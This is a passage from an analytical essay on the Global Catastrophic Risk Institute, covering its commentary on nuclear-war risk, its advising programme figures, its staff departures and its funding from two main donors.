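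Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* agreed with both men that counting is useless here but rejected Baum's alternative as a guide to what Vladimir Putin would do. It pointed out that subjective estimates can differ wildly and nobody can say whose is right. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at one in 100. Leaders also tend to make threats in public and calm things down in private, so outsiders' estimates are likely to be too high. The article favored thinking through the ways a war could start and then reducing whatever Putin might hope to gain from a limited nuclear strike.

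The two sides were closer than this suggests. Baum himself had advised people not to rely much on probability estimates when deciding whether to leave a city, and thinking through the paths to war is also how GCRI builds its models. The commentators accepted comparisons such as "more than yesterday", which imply that the risk can be larger or smaller. NATO governments had to weigh the chance of escalation against the harm of abandoning Ukraine, whether or not they put a number on it. The criticism is strongest against precise figures in headlines, like the 16.8% that one observer offered.

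### Turning toward the public

The war in Ukraine also led GCRI to reconsider its priorities. According to its 2022 report, catastrophic risk was repeatedly in the news that year, first because of the war, then extreme summer weather, and finally the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency company that had briefly been a major funder of work on such risks. GCRI saw that very few people in its field were explaining these events to the public. It had made no firm decision, but its "current sentiment" was that public engagement should become a larger part of its work, perhaps at the expense of research, which had always come first.

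This seems at odds with Baum's decision in March to often keep quiet because nuclear specialists were already making his points better than he could. But those specialists were explaining one war, and GCRI thought too few people could relate a war, a heat wave or a pandemic to the wider problem of global catastrophe and say what might reduce the risk. That work would suit a small group of generalists better than competing with experts on Russian missiles. It would also expose them to online harassment, one of the drawbacks GCRI was still weighing.

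## Advising, staff and funding

GCRI would have needed more people to take on a larger public role, and it found many of its helpers through its advising programme. People answer the yearly open call with a short email, and GCRI's *Summary of the 2021 Advising and Collaboration Program* (2021) says there is practically no other barrier to entry. Someone at GCRI then talks to most of those who write in, gives them advice suited to their circumstances, and may introduce them to one another or to others in the field. Some go on to work on GCRI's projects, and GCRI has had a little money to pay them.

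The call therefore also works as recruitment. Advising takes time away from research, but GCRI found that it also supplied people to do the research. In the first round of 2020, GCRI asked people which of its AI projects interested them (GCRI 2020). Nineteen named corporate governance and 14 named the survey of AGI projects, both of which led to publications in the 2021 review.

At the end of 2020, GCRI planned at least one new round for 2021 and was looking for ways to use it to make the field more demographically diverse. It also hoped to help people hurt by the pandemic, for instance by funding researchers who were struggling to find work. GCRI held the round and, in the review, counted participants' countries and described their range of career stages. It gave no figures on sex or ethnicity, so readers can't tell whether the round made the field more diverse. It also reported nothing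 about researchers who were out of work.

### Smaller after 2021

In the review, GCRI said it would repeat the programme in 2022, "possibly at an even larger scale". The 2022 programme was smaller, and it had shrunk further by 2024. The 2020 row below covers the round from January to July.

| Year | Inquiries | People GCRI spoke to | Individual calls | Introductions | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
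| 2020 | 60 | 36 | 41 | 13 | No programme yet |
| 2021 | 96 | 81 | 99 | 44 | 12 |
| 2022 | 73 | 48 | 54 | 22 | 4 |
| 2023 | 50 | 43 | 44 | 54 | 3 |
| 2024 | Not reported | 23 | Not reported | 16 | 3 |

Between 2021 and 2022, inquiries fell by 23, or 24%. Introductions halved, and the number of fellows fell by two thirds. The number of people GCRI spoke with fell from 81 to 48, or 41%. The 2022 figure comes from GCRI's *Summary of the 2022 Advising and Collaboration Program* (2022), which records 54 calls with 48 people. GCRI's 2022 annual report gives the number of people as 54, which would be a fall of a third, but this seems to be the number of calls.

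The review's claim that 81 conversations were "over twice as many as any previous year" is similarly muddled. According to the 2020 report, GCRI spoke with 50 people that year, and 81 is less than twice that. The claim holds only for people who answered the open call. GCRI spoke to 36 of those in the first 2020 round, and 81 is 2.25 times 36. It met nine more people through an online conference, which makes 45. The figure of 50 may come from adding those nine to the 41 calls, or GCRI may have spoken to five more people later in the year.

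On this reading, the review is right because it uses the word "respondents", and the programme summary is wrong to say that GCRI spoke with more than twice as many "people" as in any previous year. Nobody gains much from the error, which looks like loose counting by a busy small office.

According to the review, the 96 inquiries in 2021 were 25% more than in any earlier year, so the previous record was about 77, presumably set in 2019. The same calculation puts the previous record for introductions at 27 or 28. The 73 inquiries in 2022 were therefore close to the pre-2021 record, and GCRI spoke to more respondents in 2022 than in any year before 2021. The review presented 2021 as a base to build on, but it was an exceptional year.

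GCRI didn't explain the fall in inquiries. The 2022 round was about three weeks shorter, which may account for about half of the fall. At the previous year's daily rate, it would have drawn about 84 inquiries. The shorter round doesn't explain why GCRI spoke to 84% of those who wrote in 2021 but only 66% in 2022. By then it had one fewer member of staff and also had to respond to a war.

### What a conversation is worth

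These numbers measure how many people wanted advice and how much time GCRI gave them, but not whether the advice was good, whether anyone acted on it, or whether they would have done the same without it. Each person counts equally, regardless of how many calls they had or what career they later chose.

Introductions are an especially poor measure. GCRI (2023) reported 54 that year for 43 people, or about 1.3 each, compared with about 0.5 each in 2021. The increase is more likely to have come from GCRI making introductions more freely, or from the three group calls it held that year, which put people in contact, than from newcomers being twice as well suited to the field as before.

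Six participants wrote testimonials about the 2021 programme. These are some evidence that it helped those six, but people who got little out of a call rarely write testimonials. Four participants presented research at that year's meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis, which none of them had attended before. This is firmer evidence, because presenting to a professional society for the first time is a clear step for a researcher, even if a modest one.

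In the review, GCRI also expected the collaborations to produce "multiple co-authored research papers". In his curriculum vitae, Baum puts an asterisk beside co-authors who worked as his advisees, assistants or interns, and no journal article after 2018 has one. He may not use the mark for people he met through the programme, and participants may have published without him. Still, GCRI could easily have asked past participants each year what they were doing, and its summaries don't report any such follow-up.

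GCRI's fellowship is a year-end award for people who have already done exceptional work with the institute, rather than a job or a course. The first twelve fellows came from seven countries and ranged from undergraduates to senior professionals. Two had joined the advising programme in earlier years and eight in 2021, so about one in ten of the people GCRI spoke to that year became a fellow within months.

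GCRI had expected the second round to benefit from planning ahead. The 2022 class had four fellows, and only one came from that year's advising programme. GCRI chooses the fellows, so a smaller class could reflect a higher standard, but GCRI said it had also collaborated with fewer people.

### Five people, briefly

GCRI planned to hire one or more of its best collaborators full time in 2021 if it could find the money. That year it hired Andrea Owe as a full-time research associate. She had come to GCRI in 2018 as an intern to work on the ethics of outer space, while studying for a master's degree in philosophy, and had done contract work on AI ethics in 2020. Hiring a past collaborator was sensible for a small organization, since GCRI had already seen her work and a bad hire's salary would have been a large part of its payroll.

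McKenna Fitzgerald joined GCRI in 2020 as project manager and research assistant. She led the survey of AGI projects and helped run the advising programme, and at the end of 2021 GCRI promoted her to deputy director, with a place on its leadership team. Robert de Neufville, director of communications since 2016, left that December. GCRI expected Fitzgerald's promotion to go very smoothly and de Neufville's absence to take more getting used to. It decided to "let the dust settle" before hiring anyone, and reported no new hires in 2022. It therefore had no communications director that year, while it was coming to think that it should speak to the public more.

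GCRI's team peaked at five people, presumably Baum, Barrett, de Neufville, Fitzgerald and Owe. If so, it had five members only from Owe's arrival until de Neufville left. The review credited "a growing team" for the year's productivity, though the team was about to shrink.

In its report for 2022, GCRI announced that Owe was leaving for other activities after two years and six publications. It did not mention Fitzgerald's departure, perhaps because it did not yet know of it. By January 2023 both had left, within about a month of each other and about a year after the promotion that was meant to give GCRI a settled leadership. In its *2023 Annual Report* (2023), GCRI says the departures left only the two founders and calls 2023 "a relatively quiet year".

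In a statement that January, GCRI said that its team now consisted entirely of white men from very similar backgrounds, and that it was not happy about this. Two years earlier, it had been thinking about how to make the whole field more diverse. The statement shows how much of GCRI's diversity had depended on two jobs, though a team of two can hardly be diverse in many respects.

No one else left in 2023. Barrett left late in 2024, leaving Baum as the only member of the core team. Baum wrote in that year's report that he should have done much of his recent work on the organization long before.

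### A year's money at a time

In 2020, GCRI reported an annual budget of about $300,000 and enough reserves to last until the beginning of 2022. In 2021 the budget was about $400,000, with reserves until the beginning of 2023, and in 2022 it was about $350,000, with reserves until early 2024. GCRI therefore ended each year with enough money for roughly one more. It was not in crisis, but it could not honestly promise anyone a job for three years.

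The outside donor gave slightly different figures in December 2021, reporting that GCRI spent $300,000 in 2020 and $415,000 in 2021, planned to spend about $350,000 in 2022, and had about $600,000 in cash and pledges. At the planned 2022 rate, $600,000 would have lasted 1.7 years, until about August 2023. In its review, published within weeks of this, GCRI said its funding would last until the beginning of 2023.

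Part of the gap comes from the rate of spending. At the review's $400,000 a year, $600,000 would last a year and a half, until the middle of 2023. To run out around the end of January 2023 at that rate, GCRI would have needed about $450,000 in reserve. Pledges most likely explain the other $150,000 in the donor's total, because an organization may reasonably leave promised money out of its reserves until it arrives.

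Baum's curriculum vitae lists a $200,000 grant from Irlam's foundation for AI projects in 2022. If Irlam had promised it by December 2021, it would more than fill the gap. But then GCRI would have needed well over $100,000 from other sources in 2022 to end that year with enough reserves to last until early 2024, and Baum lists no such grant. His list is incomplete, so it doesn't settle whether the Irlam grant filled the gap. Depending on the answer, donors were considering an organization with about 13 or about 20 months of funding left.

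The donor's figures show that GCRI expected to spend about 16% less in 2022 than in 2021. The review gave only the current budget and looked forward to "a year of further growth and progress", so a reader would not have guessed that the planned budget was smaller. The two plans were compatible because the growth depended on new money and de Neufville's departure would lower costs.

GCRI was small even among its peers. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which also works across many catastrophic risks, spent $1.3 million in 2021, about three times as much as GCRI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does mathematical research on AI safety, spent around $7.5 million and had enough money for about five years. AI Impacts, which studies how AI may develop, was closer to GCRI in size. It had spent $240,000 and had only enough money for half a year, but it planned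 to spend $650,000 in 2022. GCRI's reserves were fairly typical for the field, but its plan to shrink was less typical.

### Two funders

Baum's list of grants shows where the money came from. It covers "select major items", so the true totals are higher.

| Year | Irlam's foundation | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Listed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $250,000 | None listed | $250,000 |
| 2020 | None listed | $140,000 | $140,000 |
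| 2021 | $200,000 | $257,000 | $457,000 |
| 2022 | $200,000 | None listed | $200,000 |
| 2023 | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| 2024 | None listed | $53,000 | $53,000 |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund directs grants to groups concerned with humanity's long-term survival. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funded all of its grants on the list, and Jed McCaleb, a software entrepreneur, also contributed in 2020. The 2021 figure combines two grants, of $209,000 and $48,000.

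Baum's list omits about $50,000 of the fund's grants to GCRI. The grants it lists up to June 2022 add up to $397,000, while EA Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute* puts the total by then at nearly $450,000. The list is blank for 2023, but GCRI had some support that year, since it thanked Irlam for continuing to fund the advising programme. That money could have come from a new grant or from what was left of an old one.

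Every grant listed from 2019 to 2024 came from one of these two sources. In 2021, Irlam's foundation provided 44% of GCRI's listed grants and the fund provided 56%. Small private gifts may have slightly reduced GCRI's dependence on them. Irlam's grants were for AI projects, whereas Baum gives no project titles for the fund's, which suggests that GCRI could spend them more freely. Flexible funding is more valuable to an institute meant to work across all the risks, and by 2024 the listed amount had fallen to about a fifth of what it was in 2021.

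### The expansion that had already happened

GCRI's *2018 Annual Report* (2018) said the institute was accomplishing much less than it could because it was so small, and made "scaling up the organization" a priority. It then had the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff and a budget of around $140,000, according to *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute 2018 2019 updates*. By 2021 it had five people and was spending $415,000, nearly three times as much, so the hope of expansion in the 2021 review had some basis.

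GCRI had still fallen well short of its original funding goal. At the start, it sought $1.5 million over three years, or $500,000 a year, and its spending did not reach that level in any year for which there are figures. The grants Baum lists for 2019 to 2021 total $847,000.

GCRI's research output also grew less than its spending. In 2018 it published six research papers and led an outreach effort to Congress on AI and national security. In 2021 it spent about three times as much and produced nine publications, not all of them research papers. The comparison is a little unfair, because the later budget also paid for the advising programme and papers can appear long after the work is done. But the review doesn't make the comparison, and donors would have wanted it when weighing the claim that GCRI was "well-placed to use additional funds productively".

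GCRI did not expand further after the review. Its budget fell in 2022, and at the end of that year it said it was no longer seeking money to enlarge the team, though it would welcome the chance. A lack of cash was not the immediate obstacle, since GCRI had over a year's reserves when Owe and Fitzgerald left. Still, limited reserves and dependence on two funders may have made it harder to keep or replace people. Baum's own explanation is that the field prefers work on single risks, but that he could have done much differently.
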